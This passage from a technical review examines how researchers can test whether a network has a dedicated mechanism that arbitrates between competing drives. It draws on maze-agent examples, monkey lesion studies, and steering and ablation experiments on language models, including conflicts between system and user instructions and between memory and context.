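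Activity related to these weights overlapped with the part of the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex that Lee and colleagues had linked to arbitration between planning and habit. The researchers concluded that arbitration is "to some extent domain-independent". Activity in other regions depended on which source people favoured. For example, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and midbrain were more active when people favoured their own experience, and the amygdala was more active when they favoured the advice.

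The overlap is suggestive because the tasks and sources of information were so different. But the whole-brain search found arbitration-related activity in about 20 places, including large visual areas, so some overlap with an earlier result is less surprising than if only one region had responded. Different neurons in the same region could also have been active in the two studies.

The signals may not have been the same either. In the card task, activity in the region rose with the weight given to the advice, whereas the activity that Lee and colleagues found followed the larger of two reliabilities. If the precisions change from 6 for the advice and 2 for experience to 2 for the advice and 6 for experience, the larger value is still 6, but the weight of the advice falls from 0.75 to 0.25. Only a region that followed the weight of the advice would become less active. Testing both quantities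 in both tasks, with the same people, would show whether the region does the same thing in each.

### A protocol for testing recurrence

To combine these lessons, an investigator can first choose the candidate on one type of conflict, then fix the components, the intervention and the expected direction of its effect before looking at any other type. The held-out conflicts should replace one drive at a time. If the search used memory against copying, one held-out set could put memory against an instruction, and another could put copying against grammar. A component that works only when copying is involved probably belongs to the copying drive, or acts against it as L10H7 does.

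The investigator should next swap the answers that the two drives favour within each type of conflict. If one prompt has "Paris" as the remembered answer and "Rome" as the copied one, its partner should reverse them by asking about Italy. A component that merely promotes "Paris" would help memory in the first prompt and copying in the second. Each pair also needs versions in which both drives favour the same answer, as in the swap test by Campregher and colleagues. In every version, the investigator should measure how sensitive the margin is to each drive, with and without the candidate. A general arbiter should change the ratio of these sensitivities in the predicted direction in each type of conflict, and do little harm where the drives agree.

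An investigator who repeats the search on each type of conflict needs to compare the overlap between the resulting sets of heads with the overlap expected by chance. Two random sets of n heads from a network with N heads share n²/N on average. Qwen3-4B has 1,152 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share about 0.35 heads on average, far fewer than the 10 and 4 that Jiao and colleagues found. But important heads cluster in certain layers, which raises the expected overlap. If both searches drew only on the same 12 of the model's 36 layers, it would be 400/384, or about 1. Sharing 10 heads would still be extremely unlikely, while sharing 4 or more would occur by chance a little over 1% of the time.

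Even this baseline is lenient, because some heads matter for almost any task. A stricter baseline is the overlap with heads that the same search finds on a task without a conflict. If two conflicts share 10 of their top 20 heads, but each also shares 9 with simple recall, most of the overlap comes from general-purpose heads. Ablations need similar controls, such as the several random sets from the same layers that Xu used. For the earliest layers, the spread of the random results matters as much as their average.

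A component that fails on the held-out conflicts is not a general arbiter, but it may still arbitrate between a single pair of drives. The investigator can test for this by keeping the original drives and varying everything else, including the wording, the subject and the positions of the two answers. If the component changes the ratio of the sensitivities each time, it could be an arbiter for that pair.

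## Editing the mechanism to change which drive wins

Editing an arbiter should change which drive wins, but so should strengthening one of the drives. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to look at what else the edit changes.

### What an edit to an arbiter should do

In the gate from the first section, m = wa − (1 − w)b, a cheese drive of a = 3, a corner drive of b = 2 and a weight of w = 0.3 give a margin of m = −0.5, so the mouse goes to the corner. An experimenter could raise the margin to 1 by adding 5 to the cheese drive, by raising w to 0.6, or by adding 1.5 directly to the score of the cheese move. The table uses these invented numbers to compare the three edits.

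| Measurement | Before | Drive edit | Arbiter edit | Direct push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin at the fork | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cheese drive, measured earlier in the network | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Corner drive, measured earlier in the network | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Change in margin if the cheese drive rises by 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Change in margin if the corner drive rises by 1 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
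| Margin in the same maze without cheese | −1.4 | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.1 |

Only the arbiter edit changes how strongly the margin responds to each drive without changing the drives themselves. With this edit, the mouse still heads for the corner when there is no cheese, while the other two edits send it down a path with nothing at the end. However, some drive edits could also pass this no-cheese test. Multiplying the cheese signal by 8/3 would flip the choice at the fork just as adding 5 does, but without cheese there would be no signal to multiply, so the margin would stay at −1.4.

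An edit to an arbiter should also work in both directions, so lowering w should let the corner win where the cheese would have won. Success in both directions proves little, because strengthening or weakening a drive directly can have the same effect. But an edit that works in only one direction, as the maze vectors did, may just be damaging something.

Finally, the edit should work on conflicts that the experimenter didn't use to find it. Some of these should swap the outputs that the two drives favour, as in the protocol for testing recurrence, to show whether the edit pushes the network directly towards one output.

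### Instructions that contradict each other

A conflict between two instructions makes this exchange easy, because either party can give either instruction. A chat model usually receives a system message from the developer, which should take precedence, and then a message from the user. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to answer in JSON (a structured data format) or in plain English. For each pair, a program checked which instruction the response followed. They tested eight models under four conditions:

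- **A:** The system message contains one instruction, and the user only sets a task.
- **B:** The user gives the instruction along with the task, and there is no system message.
- **C:** The system message and the user give opposing instructions.
- **D:** The user's message contains both instructions.

Conditions A and B measure each model's ability to follow an instruction given alone. Every model did so more than 94% of the time, so inability can't explain much of the results in condition C, where the share of responses that followed the system message ranged from 10% to 96%.

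Condition D helps separate the system message's authority from a preference for whichever instruction comes first. If a model follows the system message in 60% of conflicts, and also follows the first of two instructions 60% of the time when the user gives both, the system message has no authority of its own. By this measure, putting an instruction in the system message raised compliance by 45 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B and lowered it by 29 in Llama-3.1-8B. It made almost no difference in Gemma-3-27B, which suggests that the measure works, because that model's prompt format has no separate system role and places the system text in the user's turn.

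### Predicting the winner

Balp-Straffon and colleagues then trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, the model that followed the system message least. The probes used activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict which instruction would win. The best probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97. This is the average of its accuracy on system wins and its accuracy on user wins, so guessing would score 0.5.

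Much of that accuracy doesn't require the activations. A classifier given only the pair of instructions, the wording around them and which instruction was in the system message reached 0.80, because some instructions nearly always win. The activations therefore contain more information about the outcome than these labels. The results were similar in Qwen2.5-7B (0.95 with activations, 0.75 without) and gpt-oss-20b (0.93 with, 0.77 without).

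Even perfect prediction by a probe would not be evidence of an arbiter, because the probe could predict the winner every time by reading a − b in a network that only computed this difference. Balp-Straffon and colleagues point out that a model producing both outcomes must represent the difference between them somewhere.

A probe's direction is not necessarily a good direction for steering. Three methods of fitting the probes produced directions that were mostly far from parallel, with average cosine similarities of 0.02, 0.07 and 0.30 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The method that predicted best corrects for noise that several activations share, which can make its direction ineffective for steering. For example, if the first activation is s + n and the second is 0.1n, where s is the signal that later layers use to choose and n is unrelated noise, a probe can recover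 s exactly by subtracting ten times the second activation from the first. But a push of length 5 in the probe's direction, (1, −10), raises the first activation by only about 0.5 and lowers the second, which the probe uses only to cancel noise, by about 5.

### Changing the winner

The steering experiment used four of the conflicts: JSON or plain English, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". Each ran in both arrangements, giving eight cells of 96 responses each. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a separate probe for each conflict at layer 12, averaged the four directions and added the result to the activations as the model wrote. At the best strength, 7, system compliance rose from 0.132 to 0.530. Steering with the direction that best separated the two outcomes on these conflicts achieved only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition.

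These rates count only coherent responses. A filter was needed because another direction appeared to reach a rate of 0.276 even though 98.3% of its responses were repetition loops. But filtering can raise the rate even when steering changes no decisions. For example, if 20 of 100 responses follow the system message and steering garbles 40 of the other 80, compliance among the coherent responses rises from 20% to 33%.

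The published figures suggest that the filter removed a larger share of responses from the cells where steering worked. Six of the eight cells had rates above 0.65, including four at 0.97, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.67. If the filter had removed the same share of responses from every cell, the overall rate would have been at least 0.59, even with the other two cells at zero, but the reported rate was 0.530. The edit therefore seems to have reduced coherence most where it had the most effect.

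Steering with any one of the four probes worked much less well than steering with their average. At a strength of 5, single probes gave overall rates between 0.11 and 0.26, compared with 0.395 for the average. Averaging may isolate a shared signal of authority, or each probe may work mainly on its own conflict. A probe that raised its own two cells to 1 and left the other six at 0.132 would score only 0.35 overall. The average of four such probes would work on these four conflicts without necessarily working on a fifth.

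Results from the other two models make the second explanation plausible. Probes trained on one category of conflict predicted outcomes in other categories with an average balanced accuracy of 0.50 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.56 in gpt-oss-20b, which is close to chance. A direct test would average the probes for three conflicts and use the result to steer the fourth. Balp-Straffon and colleagues say they tested causation in only one model and on four conflicts, and suggest extending the test to all 41.

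### The two cells that did not move

The two cells that stayed at the floor are the most informative part of the experiment, because the same pairs of instructions showed a strong effect in the reverse arrangement.

| System message asks for | User asks for | System compliance after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English | JSON | 0.85 |
| JSON | Plain English | At the floor |
| Present tense | Past tense | 0.95 |
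| Past tense | Present tense | At the floor |

Balp-Straffon and colleagues attribute the failures to a limit of the steering direction rather than a fault in the measurement. But if the edit had given the system message more authority, compliance should have risen in all four rows. Instead, the steered model mostly avoided both JSON and the past tense, whoever asked for them. A push towards plain English and away from the past tense would produce this pattern.

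One of the study's sample responses fits this explanation. The system message asked for the present tense and the user for the past. After steering at a strength of 5, the model wrote in the future tense ("You will not be able to..."). The checking program looked mainly for past-tense verbs and found none, so it recorded the response as following the system message. The edit had suppressed the past tense without making the model follow the system message. If the same thing happened often at a strength of 7, the rate of 0.95 is too high.

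The probes could have accidentally learned content. Suppose the system message had asked for plain English in most of the cases where it won the JSON conflict before steering. "The system won" and "the answer is in plain English" would then label nearly the same cases, so a probe trained on the first label would partly learn the second.

Steering in the negative direction could show whether the edit gives the user more authority or pushes the model towards JSON, but only if the two explanations predict different outputs. In a published example, the system message asked for plain English, the user asked for JSON, and negative steering made the model's JSON more elaborate. Both explanations predict this result. If the instructions were swapped, more authority for the user would lead to plain English, while a push towards JSON would still lead to JSON.

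The results for lists and opening words are harder to explain as a push towards particular content. Steering raised system compliance above 0.65 in both arrangements, and a push towards bullets could not make the model choose numbers when the system message asked for them. For these two conflicts, the edit seems to have changed which instruction took priority. However, it may have favoured the earlier instruction rather than the system message as such, since the system message always comes first. Running the same edit under condition D, where the user gives both instructions, would test this, because a change in the system message's authority should have no effect there.

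A smaller experiment on the same model shows a similar pattern. In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) tried to make Llama-3.1-8B obey its system message by adding a direction taken from prompts in which a majority opinion backed one of two instructions. One party asked for fewer than 5 words about the capital of China and the other for more than 30. Adding the direction more strongly made the answer shorter, whichever party had asked for brevity. Zeng concludes that the direction strengthens instruction-following in general, regardless of role. A bias towards short answers explains the result at least as well, since general instruction-following gives no reason for the request for brevity to win both times. A random direction of the same size also shortened the answer in one arrangement, so part of the effect may not be specific to Zeng's direction.

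### Scaling one head

An early attempt to change which drive wins used a conflict between the model's memory and the prompt. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave Pythia-1.4b false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. They looked for attention heads that directly raised the logit of the remembered answer. They then multiplied the output of one such head, head 7 of layer 15, by −0.7.

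According to the abstract, changing a single head raised the share of answers taken from the prompt to 88%. On the full set of 62,992 prompts, that share rose from 26% to 86.2%, while the share of remembered answers fell from 43% to 4%.

The head looks much more like part of the memory drive than like a selector. Yu and colleagues chose it because it promoted the remembered answer, and they found that it mainly promotes words connected with geography. Multiplying its output by −0.7 also reverses its effect rather than just silencing it. If the head normally adds 2 to the logit of "Warsaw", the edited head subtracts 1.4.

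The edit also did poorly on the other criteria. Amplifying the head raised the share of remembered answers only from 43% to 50%. An arbiter between memory and the prompt should also work when the answer isn't a city, but on a dataset with other kinds of facts, the same edit made both the remembered answer and the one in the prompt less common and invalid answers more common.

Before the edit, the model gave the remembered capital more often for countries that appeared more often in its training data, presumably because it had learned those capitals better. This relationship disappeared after the edit, but the reason is unclear. The edit could have reduced the weight of memory to zero, cancelled the memory signal, or pushed remembered answers so close to 0% that no differences could show. Measuring margins would distinguish the last explanation from the other two. Asking the question without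 the false statement would also help, because the model should then fail to answer Warsaw if the edit damaged the memory drive.

### Directions between memory and the prompt

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave models a question with a context containing a false statement, and varied only whether the instruction was to ignore the context or to use nothing else. After fine-tuning on this task, versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma followed either instruction with 85–95% accuracy. In each model, they found a single direction in one layer that determined whether the answer came from the context or from the model's own knowledge. The same direction also controlled the source of the answer in versions of the model without the fine-tuning, on prompts that didn't specify which source to use.

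This is better evidence of an arbiter than the scaled head. The remembered and stated answers varied from prompt to prompt, so a push towards particular words can't explain the effect. The edit could also make either answer win, which Minder and colleagues say earlier edits to attention heads achieved only to a limited degree. It is still unclear whether both drives survive the edit. Minder and colleagues divide the task into retrieving the remembered answer, retrieving the stated answer and deciding between them. The final answer would change whether the direction switched off one of the retrievals or changed the decision. If the direction acts on the decision, an experimenter should still be able to read both answers from the activations after the edit.

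A more recent edit probably fails that check. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) computed an "arbitration vector" by comparing prompts where the false answer appears in a relevant sentence with prompts where it appears in an irrelevant one. Adding it made Gemma2-2B give the remembered answer on up to 66% of questions where it had almost always copied the false one. But this worked only when they added the vector at the false answer's tokens, which the model then attended to less. They describe this as "jamming" and as blinding the model to the context, so the edit mostly keeps one drive from receiving its signal. The reverse edit, which makes the model copy, worked from any of the three positions they tried and needed a tenth of the strength. One would not expect this difference from turning a single weight up or down.

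In the broadest test of transfer, *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) subtracted a model's activations on a question with a contradicting passage from its activations on the question alone to get a steering direction. Using a direction and strengths chosen on one dataset, they shifted Llama-3.1-8B towards either memory or the passage on four others, though by very different amounts. Steering towards memory raised the share of remembered answers from 15.8% to 83.9% on one dataset, but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on another.

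This direction includes the difference between having a passage and having none, so adding it may partly hide the passage, much as subtracting the cheese vector seemed to hide the cheese. Lou and colleagues checked this by building control directions from passages that supported the remembered answer. On one dataset, the original direction raised the share of remembered answers from 15.9% to 86.5%, and the control raised it to 72.6%. The control therefore produced about four-fifths of the effect, even though the prompts used to build it contained no conflict. On another dataset, the control produced only about a quarter of the effect, which gives some support to their conclusion that the original direction contains more than sensitivity to context.

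The edit also lowered accuracy where nothing conflicted. When the model was given questions without a passage, all of which it had previously answered correctly, steering towards memory reduced accuracy to between 80.8% and 98%, depending on the dataset. Memory was the only source available, so giving it more weight should not have hurt. Steering towards the prompt improved scores on long conversations and instruction-following, where the prompt need not contradict anything the model remembers. The direction therefore affects how the model uses the prompt in general, either by strengthening the drive to follow it or by raising that drive's weight everywhere.

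### Two lesions with different effects

An experimenter can learn more by editing the suspected arbiter and one of the drives separately, then comparing the results. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* reanalyses brain-lesion experiments on monkeys, which roughly match this design. The monkeys chose between two pictures, one on each side of a screen. In some blocks of 80 trials, one picture was more likely to bring a reward, whichever side it appeared on. In others, one side was more likely to bring a reward, whichever picture appeared there. The monkeys had to work out which kind of block they were in, so learning about pictures competed with learning about sides.

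The researchers fitted a model with two quantities. The arbitration weight, ω, is the weight on learning about pictures. It changes from trial to trial as one kind of learning proves more reliable than the other, and it resembles the gate's weight in the maze. The baseline strength, ρ, is the fixed strength of the picture signal relative to the side signal, and it resembles the relative strength of the two drives in the maze.

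Monkeys with amygdala damage started each block with an average ω of 0.179, compared with 0.374 in monkeys without lesions, while their ρ was not detectably different. Monkeys with damage to the ventral striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, had a lower ρ. Their starting ω of 0.276 did not differ significantly from that of the monkeys without lesions.

Data from the start of a block alone would not have distinguished the two kinds of damage. Suppose the influence of pictures is ωρ/(ωρ + (1 − ω)(1 − ρ)). With ω = 0.37 and ρ = 0.5, it is 0.37. Lowering either ω to 0.28 or ρ to 0.4 reduces it to 0.28. If ω then rises to 0.8 during the block, the influence is 0.8 with ρ = 0.5 but only 0.73 with ρ = 0.4. Consistent with this, the monkeys' combined starting influence did not differ significantly between the two lesion groups.

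During a block, monkeys without lesions adjusted their weights faster towards the kind of learning that suited the block than away from it. When either kind of block was possible, monkeys with amygdala damage showed no significant difference between the two rates. Monkeys with damage to the ventral striatum adjusted faster towards learning about sides in both kinds of block. In simulations, lowering the starting ω was enough to remove most of the difference between the rates, and lowering ρ was enough to produce the bias towards sides.

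The separation is less clean than it sounds. The researchers inferred both ω and ρ by fitting a model to the monkeys' choices, and a different model might divide the same behaviour differently. Each group had only three to six monkeys. Amygdala damage also affected the drives themselves, making choices less sensitive to both kinds of learning. The monkeys could still arbitrate afterwards, and the researchers conclude that the amygdala helps set the initial balance but isn't necessary for arbitration itself.

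A network would allow a stricter version of this test, because an experimenter can record the drives directly. In the maze agent, one edit would weaken the cheese signal and another would change the suspected gate, with both edits lowering the margin at a fork by the same amount. The first edit should reduce the recorded cheese signal without changing the gate's weight, and the second should change the gate's weight without reducing the cheese signal. If both edits reduced the cheese signal, the suspected gate would probably be part of the cheese drive.

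## Deciding whether the mechanism is dedicated to arbitration

A component can change how much each drive counts even if that isn't its function. Suppose the maze agent has a channel that suppresses fine detail in large mazes, which happens to include the cheese signal. The channel would lower the cheese drive's weight in those mazes, and editing it could send the mouse to the other target. It could pass the earlier tests, but calling it a dedicated arbiter would be misleading because its effect on the cheese drive is a side effect of suppressing detail.

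"Dedicated" can mean three things, and each has its own test:

- **The component does little else.** An experimenter removes it and measures the damage to unrelated abilities.
- **Training shaped it because it selects.** An experimenter follows its development and checks whether it depends on the network having conflicts to settle.
- **The network relies on it in ordinary use.** An experimenter records its activity on conflicts that arise naturally and checks whether the choices depend on it.

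A component can meet one of these standards and fail the others. For example, a gate that arose by accident might do nothing except select, and one that developed for selection during training might also have acquired other functions.

### Double dissociation

If removing a component changes the mouse's choices at forks but not its ability to follow a corridor, the component may be specific to selection, or choosing at forks may just be easier to disrupt. Suppose both abilities depend on one general resource, which has a level of 10 in the intact network. If choosing at forks requires a level of 8 and following a corridor requires 4, any damage that lowers the level to 6 will disrupt only the choices at forks.

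Neuropsychologists therefore look for a second lesion with the opposite effect, a pattern called double dissociation. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* describes the standard example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension.

A single resource can't explain this pattern if having more of it never makes either ability worse. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short proof. If production is worse after lesion A than after lesion B, the resource must be lower after A than after B. But if comprehension is better after A than after B, the resource must be higher after A, which is a contradiction.

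The two maze edits at the end of the last section should produce a double dissociation, in which editing the suspected gate changes the sensitivity ratio but not the cheese signal, and editing the cheese signal changes that signal but not the ratio.

The proof requires knowing which direction counts as better on each measure. If an investigator treats "choosing cheese" and "choosing the corner" as two abilities, weakening the cheese drive lowers the cheese count and raises the corner count, and strengthening it does the opposite. These results look like a double dissociation only because the two counts are the same measurement with the sign reversed.

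Neither direction of the sensitivity ratio is better than the other, either. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* describes Dunn and Kirsner's remedy, which is to find one pair of conditions in which both measures rise and another in which one rises while the other falls. A single resource whose effect on each measure never changes direction can produce either pattern, but not both.

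Even a sound double dissociation doesn't prove that the network has two separate parts. *Systemic neuropsychology* notes that distributed networks without separable modules can also produce one. Damage to other abilities also doesn't prove that the removed component serves them. In zebra finches, silencing a song region disrupts singing at once, but permanently destroying it causes only a temporary loss. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to sudden silencing, which disturbs downstream circuits. If removing a suspected arbiter harms arithmetic, the cause may likewise be later layers reacting to unusual input.

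### A learned gate on every head

Researchers can efficiently survey what attention heads do by using an optimizer to find which ones a task needs. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by a number between 0 and 1 and adjusted these numbers to improve the model's predictions, leaving its own parameters unchanged. The experimenters added these numbers, so the numbers are not evidence that the model itself gates anything.

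A fitted value near 1 is ambiguous, because the task may need the head or the head may make no difference. Nam and colleagues therefore continued the fit twice from the same starting point, once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0. The value for a facilitating head stays near 1 both times, because closing the head would hurt performance. The value for an interfering head stays near 0 both times, and the value for an irrelevant head moves in the direction of the push.

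They applied this to four Llama 3 models on syntax, common sense and mathematics, repeating each fit from ten random starting points. Most heads were irrelevant to syntax (63.0%) and common sense (64.6%), but 52.6% facilitated mathematics. The labels also changed between fits. Across the tasks, 84% of heads were labelled facilitating or interfering in at least one fit, but in most models fewer than 5% consistently facilitated syntax or common sense.

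Redundancy would explain much of this. If either of two heads can do a job alone, a fit that favours removing heads will keep one and remove the other, and the starting point may determine which. An investigator who finds a suspected arbiter irrelevant to arithmetic in one fit should therefore check several more. The labels also depend on the target answer. A head that gives the prompt more weight will be labelled as interfering when the target is the remembered fact and as facilitating when the target is the answer in the prompt.

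Nam and colleagues looked for separable abilities by fitting a single set of gates to preserve performance on one kind of prompt and destroy it on another. One kind contained ten examples of a task, and the other contained an instruction and one example. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on a sixth. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct when the sixth task was turning singular words into plurals.

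| Gates | Ten examples | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98% |
| Preserve examples, destroy instructions | 92% | 0% |
| Preserve instructions, destroy examples | 0% | 21% |

The second set of gates removed most of the ability it was meant to spare, which Nam and colleagues call a more modest drop. The two sets still meet the formal condition for a double dissociation, because accuracy on examples is higher with the first set and accuracy on instructions is higher with the second. By the researchers' count, the dissociation was strong in both directions on only two of the six tasks, English–French translation and changing present to past tense.

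An investigator could use the same method to search for heads that matter on conflict inputs but not on matched inputs without a conflict. The search would also find heads that simply add support for one drive and tip close decisions, so the investigator would still need to measure the sensitivities.

### Language and arithmetic

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) compared circuits for ten tasks in five language models. The tasks included subject–verb agreement, calculation with numerals or number words, and spelling out a formula without solving it. Each task's circuit was the 2.5% of connections between components that were estimated to contribute most to the answer.

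They then tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task. They ran the model on a normal input, but replaced the signals on all connections outside that circuit with signals from an altered input that called for a different answer. They measured how much of the difference in output between the two inputs the circuit recovered, as with the restoration scores for patched heads.

Circuits for calculating with numerals and with number words were similar, but the circuit for spelling out the same formulas differed, so the required ability seems to matter more than the vocabulary. Circuits for language and arithmetic transferred poorly to each other, even when both tasks required working out the structure of an expression. In Qwen3-8B, the broad separation remained when the researchers kept 5% of the connections instead.

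This is weaker than a double dissociation because the researchers tested whether one task's circuit was sufficient for another task, not whether the other task survived without that circuit. Suppose arithmetic needs components s and a, and language needs s and b. The language circuit can't do arithmetic because it lacks a, so the two appear separate. But removing the language circuit would also remove s and destroy arithmetic. Kisako and colleagues warn that a few influential connections may serve several tasks, so circuits with little overlap aren't necessarily independent. An experimenter has to remove an arbiter to test whether it does little besides arbitrate.

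### Neurons and directions

Whether a mechanism does little besides arbitration can also depend on how the experimenter divides up the network. Suppose one neuron carries s + t and another carries s − t, where s is a signal for selection and t is a signal for arithmetic. Removing either neuron damages both signals, but removing the direction in which both neurons' activations increase equally deletes s and leaves t intact.

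Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found this kind of arrangement in networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. They compared a task that requires responding in the direction opposite a stimulus with one that requires choosing the stronger of two stimuli. Their index of double dissociation rises with selective damage and falls with collateral damage. In a network with tanh units, which saturate smoothly at both ends, the index was 0.00 for groups of neurons, 0.37 for groups of perpendicular directions, and 0.47 when the directions didn't have to be perpendicular.

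An investigator who removed only neurons from that network would have concluded that the two tasks shared a mechanism. So if removing a neuron or a head also harms other behavior, that is weak evidence against a dedicated arbiter until the investigator has also tried removing directions.

### Gates that develop during training

To learn why training produced a component, an experimenter needs to compare versions of the network from different stages of training, because removing the component from the finished network can't show this. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) made this comparison for a mechanism it describes as a set of gates.

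The researchers added a steering vector for a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. To find the components responsible in Gemma3-27B, they used a transcoder, a separately trained model that represents an MLP layer's computation as many features. "Gate" features in late layers promoted the answer "No". "Evidence carrier" features, found mostly in the layers soon after the injection, responded to the added vector and suppressed the gates.

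The main gate was most active without an injection, and its activity fell as the injection grew stronger in either direction. Removing the evidence carriers roughly doubled the gate's activity during a strong injection. Resetting the top gates to their no-injection values reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%.

The gate's pattern was prominent in the instruction-tuned model and substantially weaker in the base model, which had not received the later training. The abstract makes the stronger claim that the circuit is absent in base models. Because the researchers identified the gate in the tuned model, they could have missed other features that the base model used. But base Gemma reported detecting something about as often without an injection (42.3%) as with one, so it showed no detection ability for other features to explain.

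Results from another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, help show which stage of training produced the ability. The researchers scored the model by subtracting its false-alarm rate from its correct-detection rate. The score was −11.5 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, and +9.8 after direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour preferred responses over rejected ones. When the researchers repeated the preference training themselves, the score was +14.4, compared with only +0.6 when they shuffled the preferences. This is good evidence that preference training produced the ability, but the researchers compared the gates only in Gemma.

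The comparison shows that later training developed the mechanism, which no lesion could have shown, but it doesn't show that training did so *because* the mechanism detects injections. The preference data presumably contained no injected concepts, yet training on any one domain of that data produced some ability to detect them. Many of the gates are active before or during negative answers in general, so detection may be a by-product of learning when to answer no.

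These gates also control a report rather than a choice between drives. The researchers chose them because they directly favour "No" over "Yes", so in the terms used here they are voters that other features can silence. But an experimenter could apply the same comparison to a suspected arbiter by training the maze agents suggested earlier, which differ in how much conflict they face, and saving copies throughout. If training shapes the arbiter because it selects between drives, the arbiter should grow stronger in agents that face more conflicts, and their choices should improve at the same time. If it grows equally in agents that never face a conflict, something else must be responsible for its growth.

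The original maze agent is unlikely to have a dedicated arbitration circuit by this standard, because its training included almost no conflicts in which choosing well could earn a reward.

### Natural conflicts

An edit can also act through a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs, and so change which drive wins. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls this a hidden pathway.

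To find out whether researchers could detect this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. In the simplest version, they added units whose thresholds were slightly above the highest input that any test prompt produced. The units stayed inactive on every test prompt but could switch on when an intervention pushed their input past the threshold. Switching these units off showed which successful interventions had depended on them.

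Researchers trained a method to search for a direction whose replacement changes the model's answer. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", between 81% and 100% of the method's successes relied mainly on pathways the researchers had planted, when those pathways pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges. An optimized edit can therefore produce the right answer through a pathway that the model never uses by itself.

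Measuring how unusual the edited activations were didn't reliably identify these cases. Liu and Chen had more success when they forced each later neuron back into the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. This worked well when individual neurons left their usual ranges, but it was unreliable when only the combination of neurons was unusual.

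In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of search on subject–verb agreement. Hidden pathways may therefore be rare for ordinary interventions, but this check would miss unusual combinations.

The most direct test of a suspected arbiter uses conflicts that occur in the network's normal inputs and doesn't involve a strong edit. An investigator would record the component's activity during these conflicts, then rerun them with the component held at the value it usually takes on matched inputs without a conflict. If the network relies on the component, some of its choices should change. A component that matters only in artificial conflicts may still show what the network *can* do, which is a weaker claim than showing what it normally does.

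### When different circuits fit equally well

A more basic objection is that many circuits may explain the same behaviour, so there may be no good reason to single out one as the arbiter. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that could complete a sentence such as "When Alice and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They penalized each new search for reusing connections from earlier ones.

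Chen and colleagues found two circuits, A and B, that each chose the right name every time when all other connections were set to zero. A had 1,158 connections and B had 1,289, but they shared only 96. Across 20 searches, 11 connections appeared in every circuit. The researchers conclude that such a circuit is one of many valid mechanisms, but still meaningful and causally relevant.

Many different circuits can each be sufficient for a choice while leaving out components that the intact network uses. Suppose a choice needs a margin above 1 and ten components each contribute 0.4. Any three are sufficient, which gives 120 possible three-component circuits, and many pairs of these circuits share no components, even though the intact network uses all ten.

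The circuits share more connections than chance would predict, so the results are weaker evidence against a common mechanism than they first appear. GPT-2 has about 32,500 connections in this analysis, so two random circuits the same sizes as A and B would share about 46, roughly half the number that A and B shared. Twenty random circuits would almost certainly have no connection common to all of them, whereas the twenty actual circuits had 11.

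A and B also don't seem to be two complete mechanisms working side by side. Removing A's connections leaves 1,193 of B's in place, along with most of the rest of the network, but accuracy falls to 46.2%, close to chance. B must therefore depend on the connections it shares with A, or work only when the rest of the network is silent.

The smallest circuit they found may work in isolation for a reason that doesn't explain how the full model chooses. Its three connections form a path through the first MLP layer and L10H7, the copy-suppressing head discussed earlier, and it was right 86.7% of the time. Nothing in this circuit controls where the head attends, so the head should attend equally to every word. "John" appears twice and "Alice" once, so a head that suppresses the words it attends to would lower "John" more. If this explanation is right, the circuit only counts names and should do no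 better than chance on sentences where both names appear equally often, though the full model might still choose correctly.

New predictions of this kind best answer the objection. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation a component is supposed to perform, then deriving which quantities an intervention should change and which should stay the same. The gate and the contextual push in the first section gave the same margin until the cheese drive increased. Two circuits that fit all the existing data can likewise predict different results for an experiment that nobody has run.

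Agreement between independent methods adds support. Nam and colleagues found that heads which earlier studies had identified by patching also tended to have high facilitation scores, even though the two methods work differently. Methods that both rank components by their direct effect on the logits would be less independent, and both could miss a weight-changer.

Requiring a circuit to reproduce more of the model's behaviour also narrows the set of candidate circuits. With one search method, the lowest overlap between two of Chen and colleagues' circuits rose from 6.4% when a circuit only had to complete the task to 34.0% when it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. If several circuits still qualify, the claim should be about the operation rather than a list of heads. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across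 training and model sizes while the components that carried it out changed.

### A matter of degree

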